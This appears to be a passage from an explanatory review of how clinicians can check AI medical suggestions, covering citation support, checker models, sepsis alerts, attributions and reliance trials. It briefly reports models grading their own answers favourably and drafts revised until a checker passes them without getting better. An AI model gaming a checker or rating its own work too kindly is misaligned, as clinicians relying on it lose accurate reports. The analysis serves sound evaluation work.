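The larger models almost always quoted accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should receive advice about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation included the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. A doctor who finds the rest of the claim in the quotation may assume the guideline also gives the starting week.

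Most failures were of this kind. In fewer cases, the model strengthened a recommendation or extended it to more patients than the guideline covers. Quotations contradicted a claim only twice in the whole comparison. The Claude models wrote more long sentences, which were harder to support, but they also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

The last column suggests that the models usually had the evidence and quoted too little of it. When a language model searched the same guideline sections for the missing details, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. This is reassuring about the answers, but a doctor would still have to do the search that the quotation was supposed to spare her. An explicit instruction to quote support for every point improved most models' results but did not close the gap.

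Zhang and colleagues describe their test as close to a best case, because the guidelines contained the answer to every question. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the 14 models compared, but two of the researchers labelled 70 cases themselves and mostly agreed with it. A claim that its source fully supports can still be wrong, because the guideline may be out of date or the sentence after the quoted passage may contain an exception that applies to the patient.

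### When the source is the patient's record

A suggested diagnosis also depends on claims about the patient, whose source is the patient's record. Suppose a model's summary of the breathless woman includes the claims that she had a hip operation a month ago and that she is not taking an anticoagulant. The first claim can link to the surgeon's note. The second has no single passage to link to, so someone has to look through the medication lists and recent letters, and they would still miss a drug that nobody recorded.

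Automated checkers divide a text into single claims, search the record for relevant passages and have a language model judge whether those passages support each claim. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies a similar approach to answers based on medical literature. Ahmed and colleagues report that VeriFact, a checker for claims about patients' records, reached 92.7% agreement with clinicians. How good that figure is depends on how many of the claims were wrong. If 93% of the claims in a set of notes were correct, a checker that approved everything would be right 93% of the time.

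*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Optum, an American health-services company, that drafts a note from the transcript of a consultation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracts the draft's claims, compares each one with the transcript, and checks for missing facts and content in the wrong section. A draft that fails goes back for revision, with up to three rounds in the main comparison.

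On 250 synthetic consultations, GPT-4.1's first drafts passed 75% of the time, and 98% passed within three rounds. A small model running on a local computer improved from 27% to 75%. The median round took 57.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 81.3 seconds with the small model, which also needed more rounds, so its median time per note was almost three minutes. Each round averaged 13 to 15 calls to the checking model. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, checking made up 91% of the cost of about 12 cents per note. A doctor may not mind this delay for a note she signs later, but it is long for a question she asks with the patient in the room.

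### What a second model's approval is worth

Approval in this system means that a note meets the checker's criteria. Fatehi and colleagues point out that approval doesn't establish clinical correctness, since no clinicians judged the notes. The criteria also allow up to 10% of a note's claims to be possible fabrications if the checker considers none of them critical, so a note with 40 claims could pass with four possible fabrications.

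Revising a text until it passes a checker can also raise its score without making it better. Among 183 notes that the small model revised, the checker's completeness score rose in 176, but the wording moved further from the reference note in 165. The reference notes are also an imperfect standard, since the checker found critical unsupported claims in nine of the 250, including a drug nobody had mentioned in the conversation.

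A second model needs access to the sources to check an answer's citations. Ahmed and colleagues had three models rate how verifiable answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without access to PubMed, the models gave an average of 4.3 to answers with no verifiable citations and 4.6 to answers from the database, which had genuine citations. When the models received a report on which references existed and were relevant, the average for the unverifiable answers fell to 1.4, while the other barely changed. Models may also favour their own answers. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more favourably than the physicians did.

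Even a checker with the right sources may misread them in the same way as the model that wrote the claims, which is a general problem with agreement between models. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that a checker catches 40 of them but wrongly rejects 38 of the 950 supported claims. It approves 922 claims, of which 10 (1.1%) are unsupported, compared with 5% before the check. If shared misreadings cause it to catch only 20, about 3.2% of the approved claims are unsupported. The doctor sees the same mark of approval in both cases, but she can judge it better if the checker also shows the passage it relied on.

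### Text in the record that a model wrote

All these checks assume that the source is independent of the model, an assumption that is becoming less certain. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, reports that published articles are citing nonexistent papers at an increasing rate. In patients' records, AI tools already draft notes and summaries that are later used as input to other models.

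Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when a model adds an unconfirmed diagnosis to the record. They took records of hospital stays from before language models were in use and had a model insert a new diagnosis, worded as a possibility, into an existing note. A second model then summarised the stay and repeated the inserted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always kept the wording tentative, and standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the change.

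A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the inserted diagnoses and considered 14 of them unsupported by the record. Seven of these reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought that five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is small, and the researchers inserted the diagnoses deliberately, so the study can't show how often this happens in hospitals.

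Liu and colleagues also added model-written summaries to the records without inserting any errors. When these summaries made up half of the text, another model rated the resulting hospital summaries 0.4 to 0.5 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when they added the same amount of copied or standard text. The effect was modest, about half of the normal variation between repeated runs. Having a model reword copied human notes made no difference, so the harm came from the content of the added summaries.

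Inserted diagnoses are the more serious problem for verification. Suppose an AI tool writes "possible heart failure" in the breathless woman's notes after a conversation in which her doctor mentioned it only to dismiss it. The next day, a model suggests heart failure and quotes that line. The quotation is genuine, and an automated checker approves the claim because the line is in the record. A label showing that a model wrote the line, and whether a clinician confirmed it, would warn the doctor. A link to an ultrasound scan of her heart would be better, because the scan doesn't depend on what a model wrote earlier.

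## How a flag from notes and laboratory results can be justified

A laboratory result is a good starting point for a flag because, like a scan, it doesn't depend on what a model previously wrote in the record. But a value outside the normal range isn't enough reason to interrupt a nurse. To justify a flag, a hospital has to show that the result is unusual and, separately, that it matters for this patient.

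### When a result is unusual

Laboratories print a reference interval beside most results, covering the middle 95% of values in healthy people, so 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real tests overlap in what they measure, which lowers this chance somewhat, but healthy people still average one abnormal result per 20 tests. A program that flagged every abnormal value would flag a large share of the healthy people who had a broad set of blood tests.

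The interval can also miss a real change. Healthy people differ from one another in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, much more than any one of them varies from week to week. A patient's creatinine can therefore rise a good deal and stay inside the interval. To judge a change, laboratories use the reference change value, a limit that the difference between two results would rarely exceed by chance in a stable patient:

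reference change value = √2 × 1.96 × √(analytical variation² + within-person variation²)

Analytical variation is the spread in results when the laboratory measures one sample repeatedly. Within-person variation is the natural fluctuation around a person's own average. Both are percentages. The formula adds their squares because the two are independent, multiplies by √2 because both of the results being compared vary, and uses 1.96 so that the difference between a stable person's results exceeds the limit only 5% of the time.

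In European studies of healthy volunteers, the within-person variation of creatinine was about 4.5%. With an analytical variation of 2%, which a good laboratory can achieve, the reference change value is 1.41 × 1.96 × √(4.5² + 2²), or about 14%. Suppose a man's creatinine is 70 µmol/L on Monday and 90 on Wednesday. Both values are normal for a man, but the rise is 29%, about twice the reference change value. A rise from 70 to 77 would be only 10% and could easily be due to chance.

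Test results probably fluctuate more in hospital patients than in healthy volunteers, because patients receive fluids, eat irregularly and change drugs. A limit of 14% may therefore produce too many flags on a ward. Even if the limit were right, about 50 of every 1,000 pairs of results from stable patients would differ by more than 14%.

### When an unusual result matters

Neither calculation shows whether the man's kidneys are in danger. His creatinine rise of 20 µmol/L is too small to meet the usual international definition of acute kidney injury, which requires a rise of at least 26.5 µmol/L within 48 hours or of 50% within a week. His doctor's response may depend on whether he has just started an antibiotic. She may simply repeat the test if it is trimethoprim, which can raise creatinine without harming the kidneys, but she may stop gentamicin the same day because it can damage them.

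A normal result can also be important. Someone having a severe asthma attack breathes fast, which should lower the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. A normal level can mean that the patient is becoming too tired to breathe hard enough, which is an emergency.

A laboratory can show that a result is unusual by comparing it with data from healthy people and the patient's earlier values. Showing that the result is important requires evidence about what happened to other patients with such results, or facts about this patient that are often only in the notes. Language models could help show that a result is important because they can process those notes.

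### How one system combines a risk score with the notes

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to an existing sepsis alert in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Every hour, a neural network called COMPOSER combines a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and drugs into a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. The system sends an alert if the score is above 0.75 and does nothing if it is below 0.5.

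Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 often lead to false alarms, so the system checks the notes before it sends an alert. It uses Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that runs inside the hospital's secure cloud. The software prompts Mixtral to check for some 50 signs and findings individually, rather than to judge whether the patient has sepsis. These include fever, confusion, raised lactate (a sign of poor circulation) and risk factors for blood clots. For each one, a search step retrieves the five most similar passages in the notes, and Mixtral outputs yes or no with a short justification. Because its output can vary, the software runs each prompt three times and takes the majority answer.

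An ordinary program then ranks 19 conditions, namely severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it, including pulmonary embolism, heart failure and pancreatitis. It uses Bayes' rule, which for this purpose amounts to multiplying how common each disease is by how often it produces each sign:

score for a disease = P(disease) × P(first sign | disease) × P(second sign | disease) × …

The table works this out with invented probabilities for a patient with three signs.

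| Condition | How common | Fever | Low blood pressure | Raised lactate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sepsis | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.0420 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0009 |
| Heart failure | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |

Sepsis ranks far ahead of the other diseases, though the method exaggerates its lead. Multiplying the probabilities treats the signs as independent, but low blood pressure and raised lactate often occur together because poor circulation causes both. Shashikumar and colleagues also tuned the probabilities for the signs on patients from September 2023 to make the system perform well, so the values may differ from how often each disease produces each sign.

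A second rule triggers an alert if severe sepsis is among the five highest-ranked conditions and Mixtral has found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

### How much the notes improved the alerts

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the system on past records from October to December 2023, then ran it live on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, 139 of which involved sepsis. They compared it with COMPOSER alone, which sends an alert at a score of 0.6, and with a version that looked for signs of sepsis in the notes but didn't rank the alternatives.

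| Version | Sensitivity, past records | Positive predictive value, past records | Sensitivity, live | Positive predictive value, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| With signs of sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| With alternatives ranked | 72.1% | 52.9% | 70.8% | 58.2% |

In the live test, the full system and COMPOSER alone each caught about 98 of the 139 cases, but the full system reduced the number of patients with false alarms from about 294 to 71. In a 20-bed unit, this would mean a false alarm about every six hours instead of every hour and a half. About two thirds of the improvement in positive predictive value came from ranking the alternatives, which supports Miller's argument that decision support should help people compare explanations.

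The 58.2% is probably too favourable because of how the researchers counted false alarms. The system sends an alert if sepsis is anywhere in the top five, but by their stated rule an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. An alert for a patient with pancreatitis therefore wouldn't count as false if sepsis ranked third. The sensitivity is also too favourable, because the study included only patients who scored above 0.5 at least once and so left out anyone who developed sepsis without reaching that score.

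Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false positives and agreed that in 31 of them (62%) there had been a suspicion of bacterial infection at the time of the alert. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that most such patients would have benefited from the alert. The review is weak support for that conclusion, because both doctors co-wrote the study and a suspicion of infection isn't the same as an infection. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the system sent an alert only if Mixtral also found such a suspicion. In the remaining 19 reviewed cases, either the score was above 0.75 and the system skipped that step, or Mixtral found a suspicion that the doctors did not.

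### What a nurse could check

In normal use, a message in the electronic record would warn the nurse that the patient is at risk of developing severe sepsis. During the study, the system ran in silent mode, so no nurse saw any of these alerts. The study therefore measured how accurate the alerts were, but not whether anyone could verify them.

The extracted signs would be much easier to verify than the score. A nurse who sees only "risk 0.62" can either trust it or assess the patient from scratch. If the alert also listed "fever, lactate 4.1, suspected urinary infection", with a link to each source passage, she could open the lactate result and see when the laboratory measured it. If "fever" came from a note saying the patient had no fever at home, she could find the mistake in seconds. The program could then remove that sign and rank the conditions again. This resembles the design in which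 a language model only fills in the fields of a score and a clinician can correct them.

However, the signs justify only part of the alert, because the list doesn't explain why the neural network first put the patient in the uncertain range. Alerts with scores above 0.75 would have no list, because the system doesn't consult the notes for them. A hospital could run the extraction step for those patients too, just to give the nurse something to check, but this would take some extra computing.

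The suspicion of infection also comes from what clinicians have written. An alert may therefore repeat a doctor's own suspicion to her as though it were new evidence, much like the family doctor's remark about embolism in the breathless woman's notes. Such an alert can be correct and easy to verify but of little use. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a widely used sepsis model often sent alerts only after clinicians had recorded their suspicion.

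### Dividing a risk score among its inputs

Developers usually explain the neural network's score with attribution. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a game's winnings fairly among the members of a team. If a model predicts the risk of sepsis from lactate and heart rate, and both are high in one patient, the method estimates how much each contributed to the score.

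| Inputs supplied to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 30% |
| Heart rate only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the increases each one produces. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first (from 10% to 30%) and 40 if it comes second (from 20% to 60%), so its attribution is 30 points. Heart rate adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its attribution is 20. The two attributions add up to the whole increase from 10% to 60%. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the attributions from a sample of them.

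Deleting one input at a time, as researchers do in tests of language models, gives different numbers from Shapley's method for the same patient. Removing lactate lowers the risk by 40 points and removing heart rate lowers it by 30. These add up to 70, although the two inputs together raised the risk by only 50. High lactate and a fast heart rate together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and deletion counts those 20 points twice. Shapley's method splits them equally between the two inputs.

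### Why methods disagree about the same patient

Two programs can also produce different Shapley values for the same prediction. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the program has to fill in a replacement, and the Shapley values depend on which replacement it uses.

Suppose another model ignores heart rate and gives a risk of 60% if lactate is high and 10% if it isn't. Half of all patients have a high lactate, so the average risk is 35%. The patient has a high lactate and a fast heart rate. One program fills in a missing lactate with values from all patients. It attributes all 25 points above the average to lactate and none to heart rate.

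The other program fills in lactate with values from patients who also have a fast heart rate, 80% of whom have a high lactate. Heart rate alone now raises the expected risk from 35% to 50%, so the program gives heart rate 7.5 points and lactate 17.5. These points can help describe how the findings relate, but a nurse who sees 7.5 points for heart rate will assume that the model used it, which it did not.

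When records cover many hours, analysts must also choose how to remove a measurement to test its effect on a prediction. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses three methods: deleting the measurement, replacing it with the typical value for all patients, or replacing it with the same patient's value from the nearest other time. If a patient's lactate is 4.1 now and was 3.9 two hours ago, replacing 4.1 with a typical value of about 1.5 could change the prediction a great deal, whereas replacing it with 3.9 would hardly change it. The choice of method can therefore determine whether lactate appears to matter to the prediction.

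Conflicting explanations didn't trouble the Australian intensive-care staff much, but they are a more serious problem for a developer checking whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. A hospital that displays attributions should at least state how the software filled in missing values.

### Why a contribution is not a cause

An attribution describes the score, so even a perfect one wouldn't show what is making the patient ill. If a fast heart rate added 20 points to the predicted risk of sepsis, a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, would lower the score without treating the infection. The drug might also be dangerous, because the patient may need a fast heart rate to maintain her blood pressure.

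Tests that nobody ordered cause a similar problem. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) points out that a laboratory test may be missing because the clinician considered it unnecessary. A model can learn that patients without a lactate measurement are usually less ill. A faithful attribution might then list "lactate not measured" as a reason for a low risk. A doctor who took this as reassurance would be relying on the judgement of a colleague who may not have thought of sepsis.

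### Patterns over time

Attributions are also hard to read when the record is long. If a model uses 135 variables over 48 hours, with one value an hour, a full attribution has 6,480 scores. Yeo and colleagues try to replace these scores with fewer clinical patterns. They adapt the sparse autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into more readable features, so that each feature covers only a few variables and up to four time periods. One pattern might be falling blood pressure with rising lactate during the first night.

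A clinician could check this by opening two charts for the hours concerned. The same patterns recur in other patients, so a hospital could also study how often a particular pattern led to a wrong prediction. For four of the five model designs tested, removing the inputs that the researchers' method ranked as most important changed predictions more than removing those chosen by competing methods. Four clinicians judged the patterns plausible. But a language model wrote the labels from typical examples, and a label such as "worsening circulation" might not fit the next patient with the same pattern, so a display would also need to include the underlying values.

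In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a more familiar type of display. Their system, AICare, plots a patient's predicted risk at each visit as a curve. For a patient on dialysis, this is the risk of death within a year. The clinician can select a measurement such as albumin and see its history plotted over the risk curve, along with the weight the model gave it. A language model adds a short written summary and recommendation.

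Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees each assessed ten cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. With AICare, their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and they found the work less demanding. Among the 12 whose screens the researchers could analyse, the time per case hardly changed (118 seconds with AICare and 113 without). Accuracy was 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without, but this comparison included only eight participants, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The model alone was right in eight of the ten cases those participants saw. The rise in confidence without clear evidence of better accuracy is worrying, though the study is too small to rule out a real improvement.

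Participants used the display to question the system. A chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritised cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, because she thought this contradicted conventional knowledge. A senior nurse thought it overemphasised uric acid. Another chief physician noticed that the written summary mentioned a digestive disease although the record had a value of zero for it.

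The error about the digestive disease is easy to confirm from the record, but the two complaints about weights are harder to interpret. If the model did rely on cystatin C, the chief physician had good reason to be cautious, but if the displayed weight was unfaithful, she may have rejected a sound prediction because of a poor explanation. She could not have told from the screen which was the case.

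### Similar patients and their outcomes

Zheng proposes that a system should return a group of similar past patients and their outcomes instead of a risk score. He argues that a kidney specialist who sees a rising creatinine thinks about earlier patients with similar illnesses and kidney function, and asks which of them developed kidney injury and why. For the man whose creatinine rose from 70 to 90, a system might find 200 patients with a similar rise, 50 of whom developed kidney injury. His doctor could check how they resembled him, remove those who had been taking trimethoprim, and recount how many developed kidney injury.

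This comes closer to justifying the claim that a result is important than an attribution does, because it is based on outcomes. It also gives the doctor some idea of how uncertain the estimate is. With 50 cases among 200 patients, the estimated risk is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 32%. If she asks for a closer match, the patients will be more relevant but there will be fewer of them. If only 20 remain, 5 of whom developed kidney injury, the estimate is still 25% but the interval widens to about 9% to 49%.

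There is also no single correct definition of similarity. Zheng gives the example of a 75-year-old on diuretics (drugs that increase urine output), whose most informative comparison group may be different for kidney injury than for heart failure. The outcomes also depend on how doctors treated the comparison patients. If doctors usually stopped harmful drugs at the first rise in creatinine, few of the 200 would have developed kidney injury, and the rise would look harmless even though a doctor who did nothing could not expect the same result.

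Zheng's paper proposes a design and hypotheses for others to test, so it offers little evidence that clinicians would make better decisions with groups of similar patients. The design would have one clear advantage if the prediction came directly from the group's outcomes, because the group would then faithfully explain the prediction. If the software calculated a score first and then searched for similar patients, those patients would only illustrate the score.

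### Written rationales for a risk score

A language model can also write text to accompany a risk score. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) used the records of 30,021 Swedish patients to develop a conventional model that predicts death within a year for patients leaving hospital after a first diagnosis of heart failure. GPT-4.1 then writes four short texts for each patient, covering how certain the prediction is, the costs and benefits of acting on it, what could reduce the uncertainty, and how to lower future risks.

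The text on certainty is useful because the prompt includes how well the model performed on patients with similar scores, which clinicians said they wanted to know. But the prompt inputs that Yu and colleagues list don't include attributions. If GPT-4.1 wrote that a patient's score was high because of poor kidney function, that explanation would be a guess based on the patient's profile. Three clinicians, one of whom had helped develop the method, reviewed the texts and generally liked them, but they asked for greater technical accuracy in the more speculative ones.

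In REVEAL, a system by Chaturvedi and colleagues, a language model uses a patient's last two notes to predict whether she will soon be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, writes ten predictions, each with a rationale, and a smaller model scores how credible each one is. The system's answer is the majority vote among the most credible predictions. The smaller model learned to judge whether a prediction was correct, so a rationale can receive a high score even if some of its reasons are bad.

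A senior endocrinologist assessed a handful of cases before and after reading the rationales. In one, a 40-year-old woman had a glucose of 106 mg/dL (normal 70 to 99) and a creatine kinase of 213 U/L (normal 24 to 195). REVEAL rated her risk as high. It listed the glucose under the heading "Hypertriglyceridemia" (high blood fats) and treated the creatine kinase as a marker of metabolic disease. It also cited her asthma, her cough and advice to stop taking pseudoephedrine, a decongestant. The endocrinologist agreed that her risk was increasing, but not that it was high. Her records showed no later diagnosis. The rationale presented both laboratory values as clinically important, although they were only slightly outside their normal ranges and one in 20 results from healthy people falls outside the normal range.

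In another case, REVEAL made the opposite mistake, rating a man's risk as low when he went on to develop diabetes. He had a body mass index of 55.7, which is extreme obesity, and a normal HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The rationale rated his risk as low partly because his weight hadn't risen much since the previous measurement and partly because the notes mentioned no other risk factors. The endocrinologist thought the system should have given more weight to his obesity and Hispanic ethnicity. Notes often leave out family history because nobody asked about it, so the lack of a mention is poor evidence of low risk.

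The rationales didn't change the endocrinologist's judgement in any of the cases. Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the rationales aren't unduly persuasive, but a senior specialist is the person least likely to need them. A junior doctor might not notice that a slightly raised creatine kinase has little to do with diabetes.

REVEAL's predictions were also poor. Its AUC was 0.58 on one hospital's records and 0.53 on a public dataset. AUC is roughly the chance that a model gives a patient who later developed diabetes a higher score than one who didn't, so guessing would give 0.50. Another model by the same researchers, which represents the notes as a timeline of linked events and writes no rationale, reached 0.72 and 0.67. A hospital would do better to use the timeline model and show the doctor the events in the notes, although someone would still have to explain the model's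 scores.

### Abnormal values that a model overlooks

A rationale can also mislead by omission. It might discuss a patient's fever and cough in detail but never mention a lactate of 4.1. A doctor who checked its sentences against the record would find them all true.

The COMPOSER-LLM study provides some indirect evidence of this problem. When Shashikumar and colleagues asked Mixtral directly whether a patient had sepsis, the system's sensitivity was only 34.4%. When they asked it about individual signs, including raised lactate, and calculated the ranking separately, sensitivity was 72.1%. Part of this difference is probably because sepsis only had to be in the top five to count. But the notes must often have contained useful information that the system missed when asked directly. This may be partly because the search step retrieved only five passages for a general question about sepsis,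 and the one that mentioned lactate may not have been among them.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested larger models without extra training. GPT-4o identified 23% of the patients in the public dataset who went on to develop diabetes, and DeepSeek-V3 identified 18%. The notes contained only the patient's main complaint, the history of the illness and the discharge instructions. Many laboratory values were therefore missing, so these results aren't good evidence that the models overlooked abnormal ones.

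In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians marked errors in what models wrote about published hospital cases. One of the tasks was to interpret laboratory data. In one example, a model wrongly reported an irregular pulse. On a separate benchmark, models that were new in early 2025, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, made false statements less often than earlier models, but they still made errors. A model that makes fewer false statements doesn't necessarily leave out less information.

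All of these models are old as of October 2026. Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so their error rates are poor estimates for current systems. The closest evidence about a recent model is that Claude Opus 5 tends to quote too little from clinical guidelines. This suggests that a more capable model can still leave out details a clinician needs, though quoting guidelines is a different task and the evidence doesn't show that the model would miss a raised lactate.

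A hospital can guard against such omissions without a language model. An ordinary program can list every value that is outside its reference interval or has changed by more than the reference change value, then mark those that the model's explanation doesn't mention. The list will include the lactate of 4.1. It will also include some harmless results, because one in 20 values in healthy people falls outside the reference interval, so a doctor will have to decide which ones matter.

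## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong suggestions

Even an explanation that mentions every abnormal value doesn't help clinicians check suggestions if they accept just as many wrong ones as they would without it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong suggestions in experiments on cases with a known diagnosis.

### Counting both kinds of reliance

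In the most informative design, researchers show clinicians right and wrong suggestions, some with an explanation and some without, and count how often the clinicians follow each kind. The invented figures below show why overall accuracy isn't enough. Clinicians see 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. For simplicity, a clinician who rejects a right suggestion always gets the diagnosis wrong, and one who rejects a wrong suggestion always gets it right.

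| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong suggestions followed (of 20) | 6 | 10 |
| Correct diagnoses (of 100) | 70 | 82 |

Accuracy rises by 12 points, although the doctors follow four more wrong suggestions. The explanations have made them more willing to agree with any suggestion, which raises their accuracy because most suggestions are right. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy gain might wrongly conclude that its doctors were catching more errors.

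It also helps to record each doctor's answer before she sees the suggestion. A doctor who would have diagnosed an embolism anyway isn't relying on the software when she agrees with it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use these first answers to calculate two rates:

adoption of right advice = (wrong first answers changed to the model's right answer) ÷ (all wrong first answers where the model was right)

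resistance to wrong advice = (right first answers kept) ÷ (all right first answers where the model was wrong)

Ideally, doctors would accept close to 100% of a model's correct suggestions and reject close to 100% of its wrong ones. A doctor who always deferred to the model would accept every correct suggestion but reject none of the wrong ones. Few experiments measure both rates and also vary whether doctors see an explanation.

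### A trial of three formats in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the experiments with language models that varied the explanation, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a description of about 55 words and at least one CT or MRI image. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, which is multiple-choice, but the radiologists had to write their own answers.

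Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a language model and the others to one of three groups that saw suggestions from GPT-4. The first group saw a plain output, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. The third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers left all of GPT-4's errors in place.

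| | Plain output | Differential list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of output | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Gain in accuracy over no support | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning clearly did better than the radiologists without support. It also beat the group with plain output by 7.2 points and the group with lists by 9.7. Text length doesn't explain this, because the lists were slightly longer than the reasoning. The three groups found the support about equally helpful, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how helpful clinicians find them.

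Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong, but GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers prompted it separately for each format, so the diagnosis could change along with the explanation. A radiologist who copied every answer, and so detected no errors, would have scored 80% with the reasoning and 75% with the plain output.

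### Whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors

How often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 is a more useful test of the researchers' interpretation. For the list, this means the diagnosis ranked first.

| GPT-4's output | Plain output | Differential list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
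| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with the plain output (30.6%). If they had used the reasoning to find errors, they should have followed GPT-4 less often when they saw it. They also followed a right diagnosis at least as often when its reasoning was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that many weren't judging the diagnosis by its reasoning. Perhaps they recognised the disease from the image and paid little attention to the text.

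Based on the reported rates and group sizes, radiologists gave GPT-4's correct diagnosis in about 74% of all assessments with the reasoning and about 67% with the plain output. This difference of about 7 points accounts for nearly all of the extra correct diagnoses with the reasoning. Most of it arose because GPT-4 got one more case right in that condition, and the rest because radiologists followed correct suggestions slightly more often.

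Step-by-step reasoning may still help clinicians catch some errors. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with the reasoning, so the 30.4% comes from 92 assessments by 23 people. Even if these assessments were independent, the true difference from the plain output could be about 14 points in either direction. The cases GPT-4 got wrong also differed between the groups, and some errors may have been easier to spot than others.

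Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with the plain output. When they analyzed only cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every group, the reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this second analysis leaves out cases in which the support made a larger difference. It may also have left out nearly all of GPT-4's errors, since radiologists with support were right in about 90% or more of the remaining cases. This makes it a fairer comparison of the formats but a poor test of whether reasoning helps people reject wrong suggestions.

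Rejecting a wrong suggestion also doesn't always lead to the right diagnosis. A radiologist may notice that a suggested tumour doesn't fit the scan and still not know what the patient has. The radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. But GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so this group's overall accuracy must have been below 80%. They must therefore have reached the correct diagnosis in fewer than a third of the cases GPT-4 got wrong.

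The most worrying figure is the 80% for the differential list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages radiologists from thinking of others. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the correct diagnosis was further down the list, so radiologists may also have trusted the order too much. Some might have made the same mistake without a list, but we can't tell because nobody recorded their diagnoses before they saw it.

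The result casts some doubt on the idea that decision support should help clinicians compare several diagnoses. It doesn't directly test Miller's proposal, though, because his prototype leaves the candidates unranked and shows evidence against each one.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the reasoning by showing every radiologist the same GPT-4 diagnosis for a given case and randomly choosing which of them also see the reasoning behind it. To detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists follow, they would need roughly 290 independent assessments of such suggestions per group, about three times as many as the reasoning group provided.

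### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

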